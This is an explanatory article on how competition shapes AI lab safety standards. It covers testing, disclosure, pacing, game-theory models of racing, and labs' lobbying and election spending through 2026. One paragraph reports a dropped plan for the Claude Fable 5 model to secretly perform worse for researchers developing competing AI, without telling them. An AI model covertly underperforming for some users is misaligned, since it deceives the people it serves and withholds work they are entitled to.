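# Safety standards for AI labs under competition: why companies ask for rules, and which rules can hold when rivals may break them

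## What are safety standards for AI labs, and what does competition have to do with them?

A safety standard for an AI lab is a requirement on how the lab tests, secures, discloses, delays or limits its models. A lab can set the requirement for itself, agree on it with other labs, or be bound to it by law. The labs discussed here are frontier developers, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time and sell rival products to much the same customers. A standard that requires one lab to spend time or money therefore changes its competitive position, most of all when the others do not follow it.

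In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI all said that AI development needed to slow down. In theory, any of them could have slowed their own company immediately. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) listed the obstacles to a coordinated effort: competition at home and abroad, the profit motive, and resistance from President Trump.

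### The frontier developers at the end of 2026

The three leading AI companies, all American, are Anthropic with Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI with GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google DeepMind with its Gemini 4 models. Meta (the Muse models), xAI (Grok) and Amazon (Ergo) also build large general-purpose models. Nvidia often joins these companies at signing ceremonies, but its main business is selling chips.

The main Chinese developers are Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek, Moonshot (Kimi) and Z.ai (GLM). Many of their models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. These developers trail the American leaders by some months. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmark results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max of May 2026 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 of June both scored about 153, roughly the same as Google's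 Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. The scores have margins of error of several points, so the implied lag of six or seven months is a rough estimate.

### What a standard demands, and what it costs

Most standards begin with testing before release. For example, OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of its current model, without its usual safeguards to see whether it could turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 42.4% on one test and 100% on another, where OpenAI's previous best model in this area scored 78.5%. Such testing requires expert staff and takes weeks, during which the model brings in no revenue. The results can also oblige the company to do more work. In this case, OpenAI concluded that Astra needed stronger safeguards.

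A second requirement is security for the model's weights, its trained parameters. Anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it. Protecting the weights costs money and slows the lab's own researchers, who need them every day. Competition weakens this standard less than others, because a lab already has its own interest in keeping its weights from rivals. But a lab may spend enough on security to stop a competitor and not enough to stop a foreign intelligence service.

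Disclosure makes it harder for a lab to keep secrets from its rivals. Amodei has proposed that frontier developers give outside assessors "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. These assessors could come across unreleased models and research plans, which are what rivals would most like to know about. ABC News reported that Anthropic had committed to giving this access without waiting for others, and Altman said OpenAI would follow.

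Safety demands that delay or interrupt a product can lose a company sales. In June 2026, after the US government intervened over a jailbreak (a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards), Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos from all users while it sought an agreement. According to the newsletter *DiffusionGemma breaks 1,000 tokens/second*, Anthropic called the jailbreak minor compared with the safeguards it had built through thousands of hours of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weak points. It also argued that applying the same standard to everyone would in effect halt new releases. That may well be right, though Anthropic had an interest in saying so. The demand fell on one company while its rivals' products stayed on the market.

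The newsletter also described a safeguard that Anthropic had planned for Fable 5 and then dropped. The model would have performed worse for researchers trying to use it to develop competing AI, without telling them. This might slow risky research, but it would also hinder competitors, and nobody can tell from the rule alone which purpose the company intended.

The most demanding standard limits training itself, either how large a model a lab may train or how fast it may move to the next one. Amodei has suggested an international "speed limit" on models that develop improved versions of themselves. Such limits are a form of what the industry now calls pacing, which means deliberately restricting the speed of frontier development without stopping it. A training limit has little effect on a lab's current revenue. It weakens the lab's future competitive position, but only slightly if every serious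 rival accepts the same limit.

### Which models a rule covers

A safety rule needs a threshold, a level above which it applies, so that a student's homework project doesn't have to go through months of security testing. The threshold can be based on a developer's revenue, on what a model can do, or on its training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it. Training adjusts billions of parameters over and over, and a developer can count, or at least estimate, the operations this takes. Training compute appeals to rule-makers because a developer can work it out in advance, whereas it learns what a model can do only by testing it.

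The weakness of a compute threshold is that a model can match or beat another that used more compute. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations for Grok 4 and OpenAI about 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, though it labels both estimates speculative. A rule that applied from 10²⁶ operations upward would cover Grok 4 and miss GPT-5, even though GPT-5 scored higher on the capabilities index (150 against 147). Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ would cover GPT-5 but still miss DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which came out eight months later and matched GPT-5's score with about a seventh of the compute. Epoch AI gives no compute estimate for most of the leading models of 2026.

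### Three forms of rule

A safety framework is a developer's own published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. These frameworks can affect what companies do. OpenAI had to strengthen its safeguards because GPT-6 Astra met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. But OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran or commissioned the tests, and judged the result, and it can rewrite the policy if it falls behind its rivals.

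In a joint pledge, several companies make the same promise at the same time. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord that President Trump called "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A pledge partly addresses a company's worry about being the only careful one, but a signatory that breaks it can expect embarrassment and no fine.

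A law with penalties applies even to companies that never volunteered, at least those within the country's jurisdiction, and lets an outside authority punish a breach. But legislatures work slowly while models change every few weeks, a badly written law is hard to fix, and companies lobby over the wording of laws that will bind them.

### How strong the competitive pressure is

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Epoch AI's list of record holders has eight entries between August 2025 and June 2026, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro held first place for 23 days.

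A company can lead for longer than any one of its models. OpenAI held the record from December 2025 until June 2026, but it took four successive models to do so. On February 5 it released GPT-5.3 Codex, the same day that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. On Epoch AI's figures, Claude Opus 4.6 scored slightly above OpenAI's previous best, so OpenAI would have dropped to second without its own release that day. The differences were under two points, well inside the margin of error, but companies advertise leads even when they aren't statistically significant. A model's rank can also fall quickly. GPT-5.2 ranked second of 151 models at its release and has since slipped to 44th of 242, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2*.

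November 2026 offers the clearest example of this pattern. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, and it scored a record 174, beating the 169 set by GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best score has been rising by about 14 points a year, so this five-point gain equaled about four months of ordinary progress. Anthropic held the lead alone for roughly a week. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) noted that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had about tied it by November 17.

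Other measures rank the models differently. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) placed GPT-6.2 Astra behind Fable 5.2 and just ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, and reported that OpenAI had priced Astra 20% below its predecessor. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked Astra first on a benchmark of 206 professional tasks, but found it weak at software engineering, and called Fable 5.2 "smart but expensive". A customer choosing a supplier that month had at least two reasonable choices and could switch between them on price alone.

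So much money is at stake that a few weeks can matter. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and had nearly $900 billion in spending commitments, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). Those commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so they make sense only if sales keep growing very quickly. Anthropic seems aware of how this looks. Its filing mentioned investments "that may seem irresponsibly large at first glance", as quoted in Collins (2026), *Anthropic unveils plans for largest stock market listing in history*. The company still raised $81.3 billion when it listed on November 19, the largest initial public offering in history, and was briefly worth more than $2 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after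 record IPO* (2026). Now that its shares are publicly traded, announcing a delay could lower their price the same day.

OpenAI is under a different kind of strain. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months before and about 20% below its own expectations. (Annualized revenue extends revenue from a short period, sometimes a month or even a day, to a full year, so it is not comparable with Anthropic's quarterly figure.) OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year, but it has $130 billion on its balance sheet, according to one of Forlini's sources, so it could survive a month's delay. A delay would still hurt growth, which OpenAI needs for its next round of funding.

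OpenAI's delayed share listing shows how hard it is to judge a company's motives from outside. In September Altman said the company would put off going public until it could "make confident safety decisions", while it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of around $1.4 trillion. By December it had lowered its target and was struggling to raise $20 billion. It now plans to list in 2027. A company might delay a listing because it put safety first or because its revenue had stopped growing.

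### Two labs and a month's delay

Suppose two labs, Alder and Birch, each finish a new model on the same day. Testers at both labs find that their model would help a moderately skilled criminal break into hospital computers, and that another month of work on safeguards would mostly prevent this. A serious attack would hurt patients. It would also hurt both companies, because the public and the government would turn against the whole industry with little regard for whose model was used.

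If both labs wait or both release at once, neither gains on the other, but the danger falls only if they wait. Both managements would therefore prefer a rule that everyone waits a month to no rule, and they can sincerely say so in public.

Now suppose the rule exists and Birch is following it. If Alder releases today, it will have the market to itself for four weeks, during which large customers will sign year-long contracts. It will also keep part of the benefit of Birch's caution, since there will be one dangerous model in the world instead of two. Defecting means breaking a rule that others keep, or staying outside it, and profiting from their restraint. Birch's managers understand Alder's incentives. If they suspect that Alder is about to release, they have a reason to release too, because by waiting they would lose the contracts and prevent only half the harm. This can happen even if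 neither lab is reckless and both sincerely wanted the rule. If the same thing happens with each new model, and each lab cuts its testing a little further for fear of the other, the result is a race to the bottom.

The story assumes that customers reward whoever is first. But if Alder skipped its safety work, hospitals might refuse to buy from it and its best engineers might leave. Nick Reese, a former technology policy official at the US Department of Homeland Security, suggested to the Associated Press that people could come to judge AI as they do airlines, by punctuality and the absence of crashes. In such a market the careful lab wins business and rivals have to improve their own safety to keep up, which is a race to the top. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. That is plainly true of work that costs little or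 pleases customers. The month's delay is a harder case, because Alder bears the whole loss immediately, while the attack it prevents might never have happened, or might have been traced to Birch.

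## When does competition push a lab to cut safety?

Alder and Birch, the two imaginary labs, each have a month of safeguards still to build. Each can wait until the safeguards are finished or release now, and each lab's payoff depends on what the other does. The table gives Alder's payoff in every case, under two assumptions about how much a premature release would hurt Alder itself. Birch's payoffs are the same with the names swapped.

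| What the labs do | Alder's payoff in a prisoner's dilemma | Alder's payoff in an assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait (R, the reward) | 3 | 3 |
| Alder releases, Birch waits (T, the temptation) | 5 | 2 |
| Both release (P, the punishment) | 1 | 1 |
| Alder waits, Birch releases (S, the sucker's payoff) | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, whatever Birch does, Alder does better by releasing. It gets 5 instead of 3 if Birch waits, and 1 instead of 0 if Birch releases. Birch faces the same choice, so both release and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had waited. A mere promise to wait changes nothing, because each lab would gain by breaking its promise even if it were certain the other would keep its own.

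In the assurance game, also called the stag hunt, only the payoff for releasing alone changes. It is now 2, perhaps because Alder's managers think an attack carried out with their model would cost them more than four weeks of contracts would bring in. Alder now does best to wait if the other lab waits, but it still does best to release if the other lab releases. The game therefore has two equilibria, both labs waiting and both releasing, in which neither lab can gain by changing only its own choice. Which one occurs depends on whether each lab trusts the other to wait.

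If Alder thinks Birch will wait with probability p, waiting is worth 3p on average and releasing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so waiting is better when p is above one half. Waiting is harder to justify when there are more rivals. Suppose that a single early release spoils the benefit of waiting, and that a lab thinks each of its five rivals has an 80% chance of waiting. If their choices are independent, the chance that all five wait is only 33%.

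In public, lab leaders sound as if they are in an assurance game. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he answered. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) take these answers to suggest that each firm would like to slow down only if its rivals do. That is a reasonable reading, but a lab with prisoner's dilemma payoffs could give the same answers. Such a lab also prefers a joint pause to a joint race, and it gives up nothing by offering to pause while nobody can arrange a joint one.

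Writers outside the labs also disagree about which game the race resembles. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, then rejects that case, partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of what people can do.) A blog post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, lets readers enter their own estimates of the chance of doom. This is sensible because the answer depends on how much a lab thinks it would lose by winning a dangerous race.

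### Five conditions for cooperation

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, took the same payoff table and asked what would make an AI company more willing to restrain itself. All three were listed at OpenAI at the time. A company should cooperate, they reasoned, when

pR + (1 − p)S > pT + (1 − p)P.

Their five conditions follow from this inequality. Companies are more likely to cooperate when they trust each other more (higher p), gain more from mutual restraint (higher R), and lose less by being the only careful one (higher S). They are also more likely to cooperate when cheating brings a smaller advantage (lower T) and when a race would be worse for everyone (lower P). The last condition means that fear of a disaster can help companies cooperate, provided they believe the disaster would hit them too.

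Trust between labs encourages restraint in the assurance game, but with the prisoner's dilemma numbers above it slightly strengthens the incentive to release. Alder expects to gain 1 + p more by releasing than by waiting, where p is the probability it assigns to Birch waiting, so this advantage grows as Alder becomes surer that Birch will wait. Meetings between executives and public declarations of goodwill can therefore tip an assurance game toward restraint, but in a prisoner's dilemma the payoffs have to change.

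### Meeting the same rival again

Labs choose whether to cut safety with each new model, and a lab that cuts it today can expect its rivals to stop cooperating. That prospect may be enough to keep labs from cutting safety even in a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose both labs follow a simple policy, which game theorists call a grim trigger: wait as long as the other waits, and race forever once it is caught racing. Let d be the weight a lab puts on the next round compared with the present one, so that a payoff of 1 next round is worth d today. Let k be the number of rounds a cheater enjoys before its rival notices. Restraint forever is worth

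R + dR + d²R + … = R / (1 − d).

Cheating pays T for k rounds and P in every round after that, which is worth

[T(1 − dᵏ) + Pdᵏ] / (1 − d).

Restraint is at least as good as cheating when

dᵏ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is one half. If rivals notice cheating after one round, restraint holds as long as d is at least 0.5. If they need three rounds, d must be at least 0.79, so slow detection makes restraint harder to sustain, just as impatience does.

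Ordinary financial impatience does little to undermine restraint. Suppose a round is a month and a lab discounts future profits by 1% a month, so that d is 0.99. Restraint would then survive even if cheating went unnoticed for more than five years. The prospect of a decisive winner threatens restraint much more. If each month brings a 10% chance that some lab pulls so far ahead that the contest ends, d falls to about 0.89, because the later rewards for restraint may never arrive. Rivals must then notice cheating within six months. If the monthly chance is 20%, they must notice within two months, and at 50% the agreement fails even if they notice after one. The real effect is probably larger, because a lab that cheats also improves its own odds of winning, which raises T.

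A shared danger instead lowers the required d. If racing is likely to end in a disaster that badly harms every lab, P might be −5 instead of 1. The required d then falls from 0.5 to 0.2 when detection takes one round, and from 0.79 to 0.58 when it takes three.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this more fully in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Two firms each choose how fast to develop their technology, from not at all to full speed, while safety research advances at a fixed pace, g, slower than full speed. When the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. Each firm's profit grows at rate α with its own progress and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

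The outcome depends on how the hazard compares with two cutoffs. Below (1 − g)(α − β), lasting restraint is impossible and the firms race. Above (1 − g)α, always racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm gains by pausing briefly even if its rival never slows down. Between the cutoffs, racing and restraint are both stable. In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard of 0.9 falls between them. Against a rival that always races, a leader earns 0.3448 per unit of its starting profit by racing at once and 0.3396 by slowing down for a while, so it races. If the leader expects its rival to slow down after catching up, it slows down too. The hazard is the same in both cases, so the leader's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do, as in the assurance game.

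Fudenberg and Koh then assumed that each firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys a model. In the middle range, restraint now survives only if the gap between building a model and deploying it is below a certain length. If the gap is longer, a firm can secretly build a lead that its rival discovers too late to undo. Outside that range the gap makes no difference, because restraint always survives above the upper cutoff and never survives below the lower one. They suggest that an outside evaluator working inside each lab could shorten the gap, but this would help only labs that already believe the danger is fairly serious.

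### When a penalty is large enough

A penalty can deter a lab from breaking a rule even if its rivals wouldn't retaliate. It does so when the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the gain from cheating. In the prisoner's dilemma above, Alder gains T − R = 2 by releasing while Birch waits. If inspectors catch one breach in four, the penalty must be more than 8, well above the 5 that Alder earns by cheating. If they catch half, it only has to be more than 4.

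Delay weakens a fine just as it weakens retaliation. If d is a lab's discount factor per round, a penalty that arrives k rounds after the breach counts for only dᵏ of its face value. A lab that expects somebody to win the race within two years therefore has little reason to fear a court case that takes three years.

A penalty that is too small can move business from careful labs to careless ones. Suppose the expected fine is 1.5. If Birch waits, Alder still gains more by releasing than by waiting (3.5 against 3), but if Birch releases, Alder now does worse by releasing than by waiting (−0.5 against 0). Alder therefore does best by doing the opposite of what it expects Birch to do. In the stable outcomes, one lab obeys the rule and loses customers to the other, which breaks the rule and pays the fine when caught.

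Fines can also deter only so much, because no company can pay more than it has. Askell and colleagues similarly argued that, even with liability, a company may give too little weight to a catastrophe if its own losses stop at bankruptcy.

### Racing to the precipice

The best-known formal model of an AI race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

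A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster, where e measures enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins safely, and when e is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for the team as a disaster.

The simplest version assumes that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of n teams cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, where e is the enmity between teams. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(en), so the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. The risk rises with more teams or more enmity, and falls as µ, the importance of skill relative to cutting safety, increases.

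Armstrong and colleagues also solved the game for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
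| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The units are arbitrary and the real value of µ is unknown, so these numbers aren't forecasts, but the pattern is informative. Halving the enmity between two teams that know nothing about their capabilities removes the danger, but with five such teams most of it remains. Adding teams usually increases the danger. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own ability, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

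Surprisingly, labs can become less safe when they know each other's capabilities. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e, so a leader that knows its rival is close behind takes less care than one with a comfortable margin. By this logic, the near-ties at the top of the 2026 rankings make the leader more likely to cut safety.

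Openness sustains restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model but not in Armstrong's, because Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once and cannot respond to each other. More information shows them how close the race is but gives them no way to punish a rival that cheats. In a repeated game, teams that see a rival cheat can retaliate. In practice, labs could also share information about their safety work without disclosing their capabilities. For example, an inspector could confirm that a lab had completed its safety tests without revealing how strong its next model is.

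Even in repeated games, openness can discourage firms from stopping early. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can never restart once they stop. In their model, faster detection gives each firm a reason to wait until it has seen the other stop. If the firms trust each other only moderately, a small improvement in detection can therefore eliminate an equilibrium in which both stop early, while a larger improvement restores it. When trust is low enough, both firms race until disaster strikes in every equilibrium.

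### How close the finish line is

Armstrong's race has only a prize at the end. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) adds income along the way. Developers in its simulations need W rounds to reach AI supremacy, which earns a prize B, and they share a smaller benefit b in each round. Safe developers bear a cost every round. Unsafe developers avoid that cost and move s times as fast, but with probability pᵣ they suffer a setback that wipes out their earnings. A third type starts out safe and then copies its opponent's last move. Over time, developers tend to imitate whoever earns more.

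Suppose the prize is close and large, and cutting corners makes development s = 1.5 times as fast. If all developers are unsafe, they reach the prize sooner and earn 1.5 times as much per round, but they lose it with probability pᵣ. Developers as a group therefore do better by being safe when pᵣ is above 1 − 1/s, or 33%. But an unsafe developer facing a safe one takes the whole prize instead of half, so safe behavior spreads only when pᵣ is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78%. Han and colleagues call the range between 33% and 78% the dilemma zone, because all developers would be better off safe but unsafe behavior spreads. With more than two competitors in each race, the dilemma zone expands upward, and there is no longer a region where safety prevails by itself.

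Han and colleagues concluded that regulation helps only inside the dilemma zone, and that below 33% it would do harm by slowing useful innovation. But that conclusion depends on their measure of welfare, which is the average payoff of the developers. Even when their model spreads the damage from a setback more widely, it falls only on participants in the race. The calculation omits harm to outsiders, such as a hospital that loses its computers to an attack. Including that harm would lower the risk at which precautions become worthwhile.

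A penalty can also fail in this model. An unsafe developer that is found out loses its income for that round. In one simulation, b is 4, while the final prize is 10,000 over 100 rounds, or 100 per round. Losing 4 does little to deter a developer chasing 100, and the thresholds above don't depend on the chance of being found out. Copying an opponent's unsafe behavior doesn't deter it either, because the opponent is already ahead when the copying starts. When the prize is distant, income in each round matters most, and the chance of being found out becomes the main influence on behavior. In some of these cases, developers are more careful than is good for them as a group.

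### The prize and the shared danger

A lab may race because it wants the prize, or because most of the harm it risks would fall on others. The economist Gan (2026) tried to separate these motives in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the paper's model, three labs each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. Arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them have.

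The illustrative case draws on a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human experts in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If the labs instead followed a common rule chosen to maximize their joint payoff, the transition would take 69 months and the risk would be 4.1%. That payoff excludes harm to everyone else, so the labs would want the rule out of self-interest alone.

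If labs stopped competing for the prize but each still ignored the danger it creates for the others, more than nine-tenths of the gap in risk would close. The share attributed to the contest depends on which of these two factors is removed first. Averaged over both orders, it is 65%, or 44% if the starting risk is 25% instead of 75%. These percentages also depend on how fast the scenario assumes labs race. Gan found that impatience and the shared danger explained too little of that speed, so he set the strength of the contest to account for the rest rather than measuring it.

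A common speed limit reduces the risk far more than requiring labs to do more safety work. Forcing every racing lab to raise the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5% to 25% reduces the risk only from 75% to about 54%. Gan expects the White House accord of September 2026 to leave the race as fast as before because it provides for safety controls and audits but no speed limit.

Adding competitors to this race also makes each lab race harder, if the industry's total hazard at a given level of effort stays the same. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Beyond a critical market size, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

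### Labs that fall behind

Most of these models treat the competitors as equals, but *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, gives one of them a head start. The players are states rather than labs, and each can deploy a risky technology now or wait and learn how to make it safer. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is too weak to have much chance of winning, it holds back unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close behind, it cuts corners to gamble on winning, and the shared danger falls once it draws level.

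A second finding is that making a technology safer can lead a competitor to deploy a more powerful version than it would otherwise have risked using, which cancels some of the safety benefit and may reverse it. If better safeguards halved the chance of misuse at Alder, for example, its managers might release a stronger model and end up with as much risk as before. The effect applies when competitors are holding back their most dangerous technology, as several labs said they were doing in 2026.

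There is a little evidence that people behave this way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe option was faster and paid more immediately, but it increased the player's own risk, up to a cap of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The study attributes unsafe choices to early habits, the opponent's behavior and fear of falling behind, rather than to a taste for risk alone. Participants in this stylized game bore the risk themselves. Executives can pass much of the danger on to other people, so the experiment may understate the temptation to cut safety.

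### Changing the assumptions

All of this assumes that a lab loses business by being safe. Suppose instead that hospitals refuse to buy from any lab that skipped its safeguards. A lab that releases alone might then get 2 instead of 5, and a lab that waits alone might get 2 instead of 0. Waiting would be better whatever the other lab does, so competition would push both labs toward safety without any agreement or law.

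Whether customers behave this way depends on what they can see and whom the product harms. Askell and colleagues pointed out that buyers of complex AI models, much like buyers of aviation software, can't judge the product's safety themselves. Market pressure works best on faults that customers notice, such as an agent that deletes their files. It is weakest when the product harms someone other than the customer. A model may serve a law firm very well even if it also helps criminals hack into a hospital. Drug companies also gain by reaching the market first, and Askell and colleagues thought the most likely reason they don't race to the bottom on safety is that regulation, liability and customers together make them bear the cost of unsafe products.

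The models also tend to give every lab the same aims. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) acknowledges this about its own model, which has two identical players. If Alder has the payoffs of the assurance game and Birch those of the prisoner's dilemma, Birch will release whatever Alder does. Alder knows this, and does better by releasing too. One lab like Birch is enough to undo restraint, and outsiders can't tell the two labs apart. Alder would wait alone only if preventing a second dangerous model mattered more to it than the lost contracts.

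Caring about safety can even make a lab race harder. Managers at Alder who believe that Birch is reckless have more to lose if Birch wins, which in Armstrong's model counts as greater enmity and leads to less safety. Askell and colleagues described the same problem among cautious companies that expect great harm if an incautious one gets ahead. The belief may be correct, but each lab can hold it about the other, and then each cuts its precautions to keep the technology away from a lab it considers less safe.

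The most important assumption is that somebody wins. Askell and colleagues doubted it because late entrants to a market can copy the pioneer's research and often do better, and because AI development may be a race that never ends. The record so far supports them, since the leading models of 2025 and 2026 mostly held first place for only weeks. Without a decisive prize, T is smaller and d is close to 1, so the threat of retaliation can sustain restraint even when labs take months to notice a breach.

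But labs act on what they expect, and many people in the industry expect AI to speed up AI research. Gan's model includes this effect, with research ten times as productive at the end of the 18 months as at the start for the same computing power. If that is roughly right, a lead of a few weeks could grow instead of disappearing. A lab that believes this has reason to act as if the next AI model will decide the race, even though no earlier one did.

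## What rules have AI labs asked for, and whose interests do those rules serve?

A lab can call for a joint safety rule even if it would break that rule, and the call requires nothing further of it until a legislature writes a bill. The lab then has to say which duties it accepts, and outsiders can compare its lobbying and donations with its speeches.

### From licenses to disclosure

In May 2023 OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models and withdraw the license from developers that broke safety standards. Microsoft endorsed licensing the same month, while Google preferred to leave AI to existing regulators. Congress did not pass a licensing law. In Europe, where the AI Act was already on its way, OpenAI instead lobbied officials not to treat general-purpose models like its own as inherently "high-risk," a label that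 brings heavier duties, according to a June 2023 report in *TIME*.

AI companies disagreed over California's SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have required developers of very expensive models to test them for catastrophic risks and keep the ability to shut them down, and it would have let the state sue those that didn't. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, with OpenAI arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for changes that limited the state's power to act before any harm had occurred, got several of them, and then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, but never formally endorsed it. Musk said California should probably pass the bill, although it would have covered xAI. Newsom vetoed it.

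The laws that followed require less. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both of 2025, mainly require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Illinois's SB 315, of 2026, adds independent audits. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei credited Anthropic with helping to pass all three. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before the legislature voted, but its record in New York is more mixed. In June 2025 Jack Clark, one of its founders, criticized the RAISE bill as too broad and a risk to smaller companies, while saying that Anthropic had no official position. The company expressed support once the governor had settled on a version closer to California's.

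OpenAI lobbied against California's SB 53. In August 2025 it urged Governor Newsom to count a company as compliant if it had signed up to the European rules or agreed to federal testing. Less than a year later, it held up the same law as a model for the country. In its official statement, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), OpenAI praised California, New York and Illinois and urged other states to copy them closely, warning that extra provisions would lead to "policy creep" and a patchwork. OpenAI may have changed its mind, or it may have decided that three mild and similar laws were better than whatever the next state might pass.

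The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google signed it, though Google warned that the rules could slow AI in Europe. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and imposed duties that went beyond the Act.

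The companies disagreed most sharply over preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. OpenAI asked the White House for it in March 2025. That spring Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, with no federal safety standard to replace them. The *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were pressing the Senate to pass it. Amodei argued against the moratorium in the *New York Times*, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

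Meta shows the smallest gap between words and conduct, mainly because it has asked for so little. OpenAI shows the largest gap, because it asked for licensing in 2023 but later opposed two California bills that required much less than a license.

### Money in the 2026 elections

Super PACs are American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Two networks of super PACs opposed each other over AI in the 2026 midterms.

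Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. It planned to back AI-friendly candidates in both parties and oppose those it thought would hold the industry back (Fortune, 2025). It wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its largest donors.

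Public First, the opposing network, wants stronger safeguards. In a July statement, Anthropic (2026) said its donations to Public First Action, a nonprofit in that network, totaled $40 million, on the condition that none of it be used to influence the election of any candidate. The condition is weaker than it sounds, because a donation that pays for a group's policy work can free other money for campaigns. Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to the network's super PAC, which can spend it on elections (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC*, 2026).

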